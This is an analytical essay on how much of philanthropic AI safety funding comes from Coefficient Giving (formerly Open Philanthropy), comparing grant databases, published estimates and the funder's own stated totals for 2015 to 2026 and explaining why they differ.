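The first edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, from mid-2026, lists about $400 million and 226 public grants for Coefficient Giving in 2025. By November 2026 the *Bulletin* had raised this to $409 million and 232 grants. Most of the money came from Navigating Transformative AI, but $85.0 million came from Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, which isn't only for AI. Leaving that fund out would reduce Coefficient Giving's share of the table's 2025 total from 72 to 67 per cent.

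Neither edition's 2025 figure includes unpublished grants, but the November edition names three recent grants missing from the public lists: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab; and $10 million for an institute the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they are worth at least $240 million, compared with $286.9 million for the two funds' published 2026 grants at that point.

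The *Bulletin* forecasts about $1 billion from Coefficient Giving for all of 2026. That figure comes from the funder's plans, whereas the 2025 figure is the sum of published grants. Comparing the two therefore exaggerates the growth if many 2025 grants are unpublished.

### The funder's share of each total

The table below gives the share wherever there is enough information to calculate it. The *Bulletin* rows use the November edition, with blank cells counted as zero.

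| Estimate | Year | Total ($ million) | Funder's part ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2017, forecast | 10.5 | Not separated | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 2019 | 40 | At least 28.3 | At least 71% |
| Ord | 2020 | 10–50 | Not separated | – |
| McAleese, three funders | 2023 | 80.3 | 46 | 57% |
| McAleese, all rows | 2024 | 111.2 | 63.6 | 57% |
| *Bulletin* | 2025 | 566.2 | 409 | 72% |
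| *Bulletin* | 2026, expected | 1,852 | 1,000 | 54% |

The rise from 57 per cent in 2024 to 72 per cent in 2025 probably doesn't mean the funder became more dominant. The *Bulletin*'s table leaves out government programmes and companies' own grants, and McAleese's figure for 2024 is also 72 per cent when those are excluded.

Coefficient Giving's share is expected to fall in 2026, mostly because other funders plan to give more. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and is expected to give $250 million. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62 per cent.

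These forecasts are also unstable. The first edition's rows add up to $554 million for 2025 and $1.78 billion for 2026, which gives shares of 72 and 56 per cent. By November, the estimate for Longview Philanthropy had fallen by $150 million, while new rows and higher estimates for other funders had added $222 million. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share moved by only two points.

Some money appears in more than one row. The *Bulletin* warns about this but describes it as too small to change the overall picture. For 2025, the clearest case is $1.75 million that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which pools money from several donors, gave through Manifund. Removing it hardly changes the total.

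The overlaps are larger in 2026. BlueDot Impact expects to make $11 million in grants, and Coefficient Giving is one of its main funders. AISTOF had given another $2.8 million through Manifund by November. Removing both amounts and the Long-Term Future Fund's $2 million for Lightcone Commons raises Coefficient Giving's share from 54.0 to 54.5 per cent.

Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient Giving. Adding his $29.03 million for SFF's main round and the roughly $5 million expected for the first Lightcone round to Coefficient Giving's money raises the share to about 56 per cent. The overlaps the *Bulletin* identifies are therefore minor, as it reports.

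### The years before the funder was dominant

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, says it helped start the field in 2015. It began funding AI safety that year but was far from the largest donor. Elon Musk's $10 million gift to FLI was more than eight times Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 grant to the same programme, and about three times the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of the whole field's spending that year.

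Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* treats 2015 as a turning point because Musk's gift to FLI, together with $1 billion for OpenAI from Musk and other wealthy backers, "dwarfed existing philanthropic efforts" on AI. The $1 billion was a pledge, and OpenAI was meant to build advanced AI as well as make it safe, so most of that sum doesn't belong in a safety total. Even without the OpenAI money, Musk was the largest new donor of 2015 by a wide margin.

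Musk's gift mattered for more than one year. FLI planned to award about $6 million of it alongside $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy. The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that researchers spent 37 per cent of the combined money in 2016, which would be about $2.7 million, or 40 per cent of the field's spending that year. Musk's share would be about a third of the field's spending, and Open Philanthropy's would be about 7 per cent, plus whatever its other grantees spent.

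Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy's AI programme began in 2016 and quickly became the field's main grantmaker. 2017 is a reasonable starting date for its dominance, at least by award year, because OpenAI's $30 million grant was awarded then. 80,000 Hours estimates that it was supplying most of the field's money by 2019.

There have been exceptions since. In 2021 FLI received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million, about twice the $336 million that McAleese estimates Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety up to 2023. McAleese leaves the donation out of the yearly chart, which is sensible for a chart of spending because FLI could not use so much money quickly. Its listed grants for 2025 total only $7.08 million. But the chart counts the full value of Open Philanthropy's five-year grants in the year of the award. If it counted the FLI donation the same way, Open Philanthropy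 would not be the largest donor in 2021.

The FTX Future Fund was another large donor, but only for about half of 2022. Open Philanthropy has dominated partly because it has kept giving, while the large sums from Musk, the cryptocurrency donor and FTX did not lead to steady yearly grants on that scale.

### Larger grants or better records

Open Philanthropy's share of these estimates is high partly because it gives more than any other funder and partly because analysts can find its grants more easily.

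The gap between the largest funder and the next largest is too wide for record-keeping alone to explain. In 2025 Coefficient Giving's published grants were almost seven times the $60 million listed for Longview, the next largest funder in the table. Open Philanthropy has also written that it gives far more to the issue than any of the other philanthropists it shares grant opportunities with. A larger donor could exist outside that group, but the field is so small that the donor's grantees would probably know about it.

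Staff numbers provide a check that doesn't depend on the grants database. The *Bulletin* estimates that 75 full-time staff work on Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants, out of 140 for all the funders in its table, or 54 per cent. Staff numbers are only a rough guide to spending, since AISTOF expects to give $40 million in 2026 with about one full-time employee. But the 54 per cent share is consistent with Coefficient Giving being much larger than the other funders.

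In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024), Benjamin Todd, who had just helped SFF choose grants, estimated that more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding came from Good Ventures, and that individual organisations often got 80 per cent of their money from it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of its top grantees want no more than a minority of their funding from one source, which suggests that large alternatives are hard to find.

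Good Ventures' share of funding varies a great deal within the field. Todd lists several kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding or would not fully fund, and guesses that organisations doing such work could access only about 25 per cent of the available philanthropic money. If that is right, Good Ventures controlled about 75 per cent of the total while giving some organisations nothing.

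Poor records for other donors probably raise the funder's apparent share too. Several of them publish little or nothing:

- **Longview Philanthropy** moves most of its money by advising private donors. The $60 million for 2025 comes from a post by a staff member, who wrote "over $60M".
- **Astralis Foundation**, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, has no figure for 2025, although it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months.
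- **AISTOF** publishes no yearly totals. Manifund estimates its lifetime giving at $47 million but can assign only 9 per cent of that to particular grants.
- **The OpenAI Foundation** said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its programme on risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. It had published no list of them by November.

An analyst who used only public grant lists could easily miss Longview. A reader of *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a dataset on giving across effective altruism, pointed out that it omitted Longview and Founders Pledge, another organisation that advises donors. Removing Longview from the *Bulletin*'s 2025 table would raise Coefficient Giving's share from 72 to 81 per cent. Adding $20 million for Astralis, roughly its early yearly rate, would lower it to 70 per cent.

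Other funders' databases have gaps as well. The *Bulletin* compares two records of the Long-Term Future Fund's giving and finds that the public one is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, or 14 per cent of everything the fund has given.

Companies' spending on safety research is even harder to count, because it is part of their ordinary internal spending. McAleese estimates it by multiplying the number of safety researchers at each company by their salary, then roughly doubling the result to cover offices, benefits and computing. For example, twenty researchers earning $300,000 each would cost $12 million a year. The estimated total for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

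McAleese considers this estimate conservative because companies like OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than safety nonprofits do. It also relies on an old assumption that Anthropic has 164 employees and 10 to 40 safety researchers, so it is a poor guide to what the company spends now.

The estimate for universities is even less certain. McAleese's best guess is about $1 million a year, excluding the National Science Foundation programme, but the model's range is $220,000 to $64 million. The low end counts only academics connected to effective altruism. The high end includes a discounted share of research on topics such as robustness and transparency, which computer scientists may study for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

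Grant totals also leave out the value of people's work beyond what they are paid. 80,000 Hours valued the labour of about 430 highly engaged people working on AI at $43 million a year, slightly more than the $40 million in funding. It assumed $100,000 per person and warned that this could be wrong by a factor of ten. Adding labour would roughly halve Open Philanthropy's share, but most donors are not asking about the combined total.

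### How far the share could fall

In McAleese's figures for 2023, Open Philanthropy accounts for 57 per cent of the $80.3 million from the three main funders. Adding the best guesses for companies, universities and small individual donors raises the total to about $125 million and lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 37 per cent. With the high estimates for companies and universities, the total is about $200 million and the share is 23 per cent.

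Open Philanthropy is still the largest single source in both cases, because the company and university money comes from many organisations. So "largest funder" is a much safer description than "majority funder", unless the writer specifies philanthropic money.

The next table adds different amounts of uncounted money from other sources to the totals for 2024 and 2025.

| Uncounted money from others | Funder's share, 2024 | Funder's share, 2025 |
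|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57% | 72% |
| $50 million | 39% | 66% |
| $100 million | 30% | 61% |
| $250 million | 18% | 50% |
| $500 million | 10% | 38% |

For 2024, only $16 million of uncounted money would bring the share down to half, and the old estimate for companies is twice that. For 2025, it would take about $252 million, or 1.6 times what the *Bulletin* lists for all other funders combined. Private donors may have given some of that without publishing it, but $252 million is a lot to go unreported. Companies could plausibly have spent that much on their own research.

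The main table already leaves out very large commitments. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power valued at $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents. The *Bulletin* mentions this separately. At $50 million a year, it would exceed the total expected from Lightcone Commons in 2026. However, the donation is not in cash, and NVIDIA set the value itself.

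Counting missing grants can also raise the funder's share, if the funder made them. Replacing McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving states for that year would bring the share to 78 per cent. An analyst who adds estimates of unpublished spending for everyone else but keeps the funder's published total will understate its share.

One of the funder's comparisons points to a much lower share. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic funding for climate work was about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, at least four times McAleese's total. Even the funder's own $168 million would be 22 to 37 per cent of that.

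This is difficult to reconcile with Todd's estimate of more than half. If the funder had supplied half, the total would be at most $336 million, and climate funding would have to be 27 to 45 times as large. Coefficient Giving may have used a wider definition of AI safety and security, known of undisclosed gifts, or rounded heavily to make a general point. The post doesn't break the estimate down, and it calls the funder and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic total, so it is weak evidence for a share as low as 22 per cent. But it is still a good reason not to treat McAleese's $111 million as close to complete.

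### Estimates that use the same data

Much of the agreement among these sources comes from shared data. 80,000 Hours and McAleese both used Open Philanthropy's database, and the *Bulletin* uses the fund listings that replaced it. If the funder doesn't publish a grant, all three miss it. Comparing their figures can reveal mistakes in adding or labelling, but not how much money is missing from the record.

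The same problem affects less obvious sources. Campos and Schiff write that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million to the field by 2023, close to McAleese's $336 million, but they cite Open Philanthropy itself. The agreement therefore shows only that the funder's own count roughly matches McAleese's count of its grants.

Manifund has made the most ambitious attempt to include less visible donors. *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced its database, which then held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders, including rough guesses for those that don't report their giving. By November, the total had reached $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. The database covers grants going back many years, so this $700 million increase in about three months mostly reflects records Manifund added rather than new giving.

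Manifund's *Trace* is a better source for other donors than for Coefficient Giving. It draws on tax filings and recipients' disclosures, which can reveal grants that a funder hasn't listed. For Coefficient Giving, it also imports the public grant list, so that part of the total has the same gaps as the *Bulletin*. AI assigns most of its cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong.

Reusing an estimate can also introduce errors. McAleese's overview gives $9 million as the Centre for Effective Altruism's estimate of total spending in 2017. The original review gave a different number, which was a forecast published in February that its author called "a very loose guess". The overview leaves out that warning.

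The Centre for Effective Altruism's method is still the most useful independent check, because it starts with the organisations doing the work. An analyst could add up the yearly spending of the 50 largest AI safety nonprofits from their accounts, then ask each one what share came from Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. For example, BlueDot's chief executive said in September 2026 that it had raised $71 million in total. Its two large published grants from the funder, in 2024 and 2025, come to about $30.6 million, or 43 per cent of that total. BlueDot could say how much of the rest came from other donors and how much came from other grants by the same funder.

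## Database totals compared with the funder's own totals

Coefficient Giving published its AI safety totals for 2024 to 2026 in a September 2026 post. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than the $351 million for all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity, which received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026 by the time of the post.

The post's author is almost certainly Emily Oehlsen, the funder's president. The author describes leading AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking for 18 months, with George Rosenfeld as deputy. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* announced in March 2025, 18 months before the post, that Oehlsen was taking over the AI work that month.

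| Year | Total from public entries ($ million) | Funder-stated total ($ million) | Funder-stated total as a multiple of the public one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 63.6 (McAleese) | 168 | 2.6 |
| 2025 | 400, later 409 (*Bulletin*) | 351 | 0.9 |
| 2026 | 287 by November (*Bulletin*) | Over 1,000 expected | – |

The funder's figure for 2024 is much larger than the *Bulletin*'s total from public entries, but its figure for 2025 is smaller. Unpublished grants can only make the public total too low, so they can't explain the 2025 difference. The *Bulletin* must be counting some grants that the funder's figure leaves out.

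The reversal also makes it risky to combine the two database totals in one series. An analyst who put McAleese's figure for 2024 next to the *Bulletin*'s for 2025 would conclude that the funder's AI safety spending grew more than sixfold in a year. It roughly doubled according to the funder's own figures, and this is more believable because the funder presumably used the same definition for both years.

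### Whether governance grants are included

Open Philanthropy's description of its own totals mentions technical safety, security and field-building, but not AI governance. The database's AI label does include governance grants, such as $2,995,207 to the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2025, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* listed governance and policy as a separate part of the funder's AI safety grantmaking, alongside technical research and capacity building.

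A forecast from the same period allows a rough test. Rosenfeld and maura (2025), in *Open Phil's GCR team is growing*, expected "well over $500M" in AI and biosecurity grants that year, more than 60 per cent above 2024. If those figures were exactly $500 million and 60 per cent, the 2024 total would be about $310 million.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI and biosecurity together | About 310 | 500 |
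| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | 168 | 351 |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 |
| Left over | About 110 | 84 |

In both years, a large sum falls outside biosecurity and the three named kinds of AI work. Governance and policy is the most likely explanation, because it is the only large AI programme the description leaves out. But the $500 million was a forecast made six weeks before the year ended, and it may also include capacity-building grants that weren't specifically about AI.

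However, Open Philanthropy put its technical AI safety research grants for 2024 at roughly $50 million, which leaves $118 million of the $168 million for security and field-building. The whole capacity-building focus area, including its work on biosecurity and effective altruism, grew by only about $90 million between May 2024 and May 2025. The remaining $28 million or more must have come from outside that area, and some of it may have been governance money.

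Part of the answer may be that "security" overlaps with governance. One of the jobs Rosenfeld and maura advertised was on the AI governance and policy team, working on information security, model evaluations and AI companies' safety frameworks. The funder's totals therefore probably include some of that team's grants but leave out most of its policy work. Outsiders can't confirm this without a list of grants.

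### Possible causes of the differences

The next table estimates how much each possible cause could contribute to the differences. It uses the *Bulletin*'s later figure of $409 million for 2025.

| Possible cause | 2024: funder's total $104 million higher | 2025: funder's total $58 million lower |
|---|---|---|
| Field-building under other labels | Up to about $90 million | Little, because the *Bulletin* counts both funds |
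| Late entries | Roughly $6 million to $26 million | Wrong direction |
| Withheld grants | Unknown | Wrong direction |
| Other donors' money | Unknown, perhaps $25 million | Unknown |
| Non-AI grants in the wider fund | Little | Up to $85 million |
| Governance grants | Wrong direction | Perhaps $84 million |
| Different dating | Some, but far from all | Possibly most of it |

**Field-building** is probably the main reason for the 2024 gap, if McAleese's total mostly follows the AI label. The $90 million is a ceiling based on the growth of the capacity-building counter. The true amount is lower because that category also funded other causes, but it is hard to say how much lower. The 2024 grants to BlueDot and to AI Safety Support for MATS, both labelled as capacity building, total only $7.4 million, so an analyst would have to go through many smaller grants to find the rest.

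McAleese's 2024 figure dates from January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, so grants from the last months of 2024 had little time to appear in the database. The funder's rounded counter for the AI focus area rose by between $70 million and $90 million from May 2024 to May 2025. If calendar 2024 was similar, McAleese's $63.6 million left out between $6 million and $26 million of AI-labelled grants.

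A second comparison, of spending on technical research, uses more closely matched definitions. The analyst who sorted grants by hand about two months before the end of 2024 found $28 million for technical AI safety. The funder later gave the year's total as $40 million in one place and roughly $50 million in another, so the analyst had found between 56 and 70 per cent of the money. For evaluations and benchmarks, the analyst found about $19 million, while Open Philanthropy reported spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents alone. Some of the missing grants were added to the database late, and the funder hadn't yet made others when the analyst counted.

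The $104 million gap doesn't show whether the funder withheld a lot of spending from the database, because field-building and late entries could together account for all of it. If the funder's total excludes governance, the comparable published total is at most about $140 million ($50 million for technical research and $90 million for capacity building). The remaining $28 million could be withheld grants, security grants or other donors' money, and there is no way to divide it among them.

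Outside donors supplied 15 per cent of Open Philanthropy's 2024 funds. If they supplied the same share of its AI funding, their part would be about $25 million of the $168 million. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy counts these donors' grants among its own commitments. In 2025 this money could raise either total, because the new fund listings may include it too.

**Non-AI grants.** The *Bulletin*'s 2025 total includes $85.0 million from Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities. Without that fund, the public total is $324.3 million, $27 million below the funder's $351 million, and the reversal disappears. Some of the fund's grants are for AI safety, so not all of it should be excluded, but if about two thirds of its money went to other things, that would explain the reversal.

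**Governance.** The $84 million left over in 2025 is also larger than the reversal. Governance alone could explain the difference if the funder's total excludes all of that money and the *Bulletin*'s includes most of it. Governance has the opposite effect in 2024, because McAleese's total includes governance grants and removing them to match the funder's definition would widen the gap beyond $104 million.

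The funder counts what it "committed" in a year, while the database gives the date of each award, and the two dates may differ. This can't explain much of the 2024 gap. McAleese's totals for 2023 and 2024 add up to $109.6 million, so even moving every 2023 grant into 2024 would leave the total $58 million short of the funder's.

Differences between award dates and commitment dates could matter more in 2025, when individual grants were larger. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI secured its funding in 2025 but announced it in January 2026. The funder probably counts its $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI in 2025, as the database does. Two grants of that size would account for almost the entire reversal if they had award dates in 2025 and commitment dates in another year, but there is no evidence that this happened.

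### A decline that disappeared

In November 2025 Jacco Rubens published *Historical EA funding data*, a dataset of effective altruism funding, after finding no figures newer than a 2022 post. The dataset at first left out Longview and Founders Pledge. Its yearly totals cover every cause, including global health and animal welfare, but they depend heavily on Open Philanthropy's database.

Rubens combined the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell, EA Funds and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and added summary figures from Animal Charity Evaluators. He removed Open Philanthropy grants that also appeared in GiveWell's or EA Funds' lists, and converted everything to 2025 dollars. Since 2025 wasn't over, he estimated how much of the year each funder's data covered and scaled the data up to a full year. GiveWell's list looked complete to the end of June, for example, so he dropped the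 later grants and doubled the rest.

The result seemed to show a steady decline in giving since 2022. Rubens warned that the 2025 figures were rough, and he suspected that the apparent fall in GiveWell's grants was misleading. One reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million in 2025. Rubens had estimated only about $195 million by doubling the total for the first half of the year.

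Another commenter, apparently a forum user called MHR, raised the same problem with Open Philanthropy. MHR thought its database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks.

This estimate seems to come from a discussion of a post by Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker on Open Philanthropy's AI governance team. Brewer wrote in *A personal take on why (and why not) to work on AI* that the organisation spent more than $500 million a year on global catastrophic risks. A reader asked why the database listed only $240 million for 2025 so far. Brewer replied that the $500 million came from a job posting and included grants that staff expected to make by the end of the year. Brewer added that Open Philanthropy didn't publish every grant and that the website was a little behind.

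The database contained 48 per cent of the expected total, and "as much as half" is a fair description of the rest. But some of the rest was absent because Open Philanthropy hadn't made those grants yet.

Rubens then replaced Open Philanthropy's figures for 2024 and 2025 with ones that allowed for late and withheld grants. Brewer's reply covers only 2025, so Rubens may have worked out the 2024 figure from the 60 per cent increase that Rosenfeld and maura reported, in which case both years' figures would be based on recruitment notices. Rubens also corrected GiveWell's total and added Longview and Founders Pledge.

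With these changes, the decline disappeared. Rubens wrote that the new data contradicted his earlier conclusion and noted that he no longer endorsed some of his observations. He also warned that the new Open Philanthropy figures were "really not comparable with earlier years". The figures up to 2023 still included only published grants, so the corrected series could exaggerate growth.

Comparing 2023 with 2024 avoids the incomplete year. According to one reader, Luke Moore and Sjir Hoeijmakers made this comparison with a much longer list of funders and found that giving had increased. Even in Rubens's original data, AI funding did better than the overall trend. When a reader asked for more detail, Rubens did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants, which showed more money for AI than in the previous five years or so and about the same for other long-term risks.

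A similar problem came up three months later. In *EA Grants Database*, Foerster (2026) announced a website that automatically collects several funders' grants. That day, MHR noticed that the site listed no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although the funder's pages had newer ones. Foerster fixed this within hours, but until then users could have mistaken a fault in data collection for a halt in grantmaking.

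### How much of 2025 was still missing a year later

Much of the half that seemed to be missing from the 2025 listings at the time of Brewer's exchange was only late. By November 2026 the two funds in the *Bulletin* listed $409 million for 2025, excluding biosecurity. The earlier total of $240 million appears to have included biosecurity, so at least $169 million was added after the exchange, about two thirds of the $260 million that had seemed to be missing.

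Adding the funder's $65 million for biosecurity brings the public total to $474 million, assuming the funder published all of it. That is 5 per cent less than $500 million. The forecast may not have covered Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, and leaving that out lowers the total to $389 million, 22 per cent less than $500 million.

The missing share of 2025 grants is therefore probably between 5 and 25 per cent. It would be higher if the funder gave well over $500 million that year, or if it withheld some biosecurity grants from the database. If it gave $550 million, the range would be 14 to 29 per cent. All these estimates are well below half, so an analyst shouldn't double an old year's database total to correct for missing grants.

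### Three large grants in 2026

Grants have become so large that missing one or two can badly distort a yearly total. According to Coefficient Giving, it made most of its GCR grants over $20 million, counting every year of its history, in 2026. Three of that year's AI grants are especially large:

- **Resolution**, led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far. Of this, $52 million is conditional.
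- **Redwood Research** is due to receive more than $70 million over two years.
- **Epoch AI** is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what the funder gave it in the previous four.

Together they come to about $298 million, or 85 per cent of what the funder committed in 2025. Resolution's grant alone is almost as large as the funder's $168 million total for 2024. An analyst who missed that grant would understate a $1 billion annual total by 16 per cent.

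A total of commitments can reasonably include Resolution's full $160 million, but $52 million of that is conditional, which is seldom an issue with smaller grants. If the conditions aren't met, the organisation will receive only $108 million. If the funder then reduced the entry, as it has done after refunds, the 2026 total would fall by $52 million years after analysts first published it.

Yearly totals also depend on how multi-year grants are counted. Redwood's and Epoch's grants add $138 million to 2026 if counted in full, or about $58 million if divided equally across their years. The headline of Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, published by The Next Web, describes Redwood as running on a $36 million grant, about half of the funder's figure of $72 million over two years. The headline may refer to one year's money, though it could also mean a different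 grant.

The public lists still lacked Resolution's and Redwood's grants in November 2026. Adding those grants and the one for Jacob Tsimerman's institute would raise the two funds' public total for the year from $287 million to at least $527 million.

If grantmaking speeds up and publication doesn't, more of the year's money will be unpublished at any given time. Coefficient Giving now needs fewer people to approve a typical grant, and it approved Tsimerman's 12 days after the first conversation, but it still typically takes up to a few months to publish an entry. The $352 million from August was about a third of what the funder expected to commit in all of 2026. Someone who downloaded the listings in September would probably have missed most of August's money.

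### Which total to use

The funder's own totals are better for judging how much it gives and how fast its giving is growing. They should include grants published late or withheld from the database, and they don't depend on how a fellowship was labeled. For 2024, the funder's figure of $168 million is a much better estimate of its AI safety commitments than the database's $63.6 million, though it is still too low if it leaves out governance.

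But nobody outside the organisation can check these totals, and the funder's own figures don't always agree. For technical AI safety in 2024, it has reported both $40 million and roughly $50 million. In November 2025, *Technical AI Safety Roles at Open Philanthropy* gave an expected total of over $130 million for the year, while Rosenfeld and maura put the team's grants at about $150 million "over the past year". The $150 million may cover a different twelve months, and the 2024 discrepancy may have an equally innocent explanation. Still, differences of 15 to 25 per cent within one programme suggest that we shouldn't treat $168 million or $351 million as exact.

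Most of these figures also come from posts meant to attract job applicants or ambitious proposals, and a large, fast-growing budget helps attract both. People writing such posts have little reason to explain exactly what a total includes. This is no reason to think the funder made the figures up, and it has also published less flattering information, including an admission that its technical AI safety spending grew too slowly in 2024.

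The database is the only option for questions about particular grants, such as how much went to interpretability research or which organisations depend on one funder. Analysts can also use it to compare spending over time if they apply the same filter to every year and leave out the most recent year.

Analysts could compare the database with the funder's total by recounting 2024 from the current listings, since nearly all of that year's late entries should have appeared by now. If the recount included field-building and excluded policy grants, any large shortfall from $168 million would consist mostly of withheld grants and other donors' money. The funder could make this comparison much more precise by breaking the $168 million down into technical research, security and field-building, which wouldn't identify any grantee.
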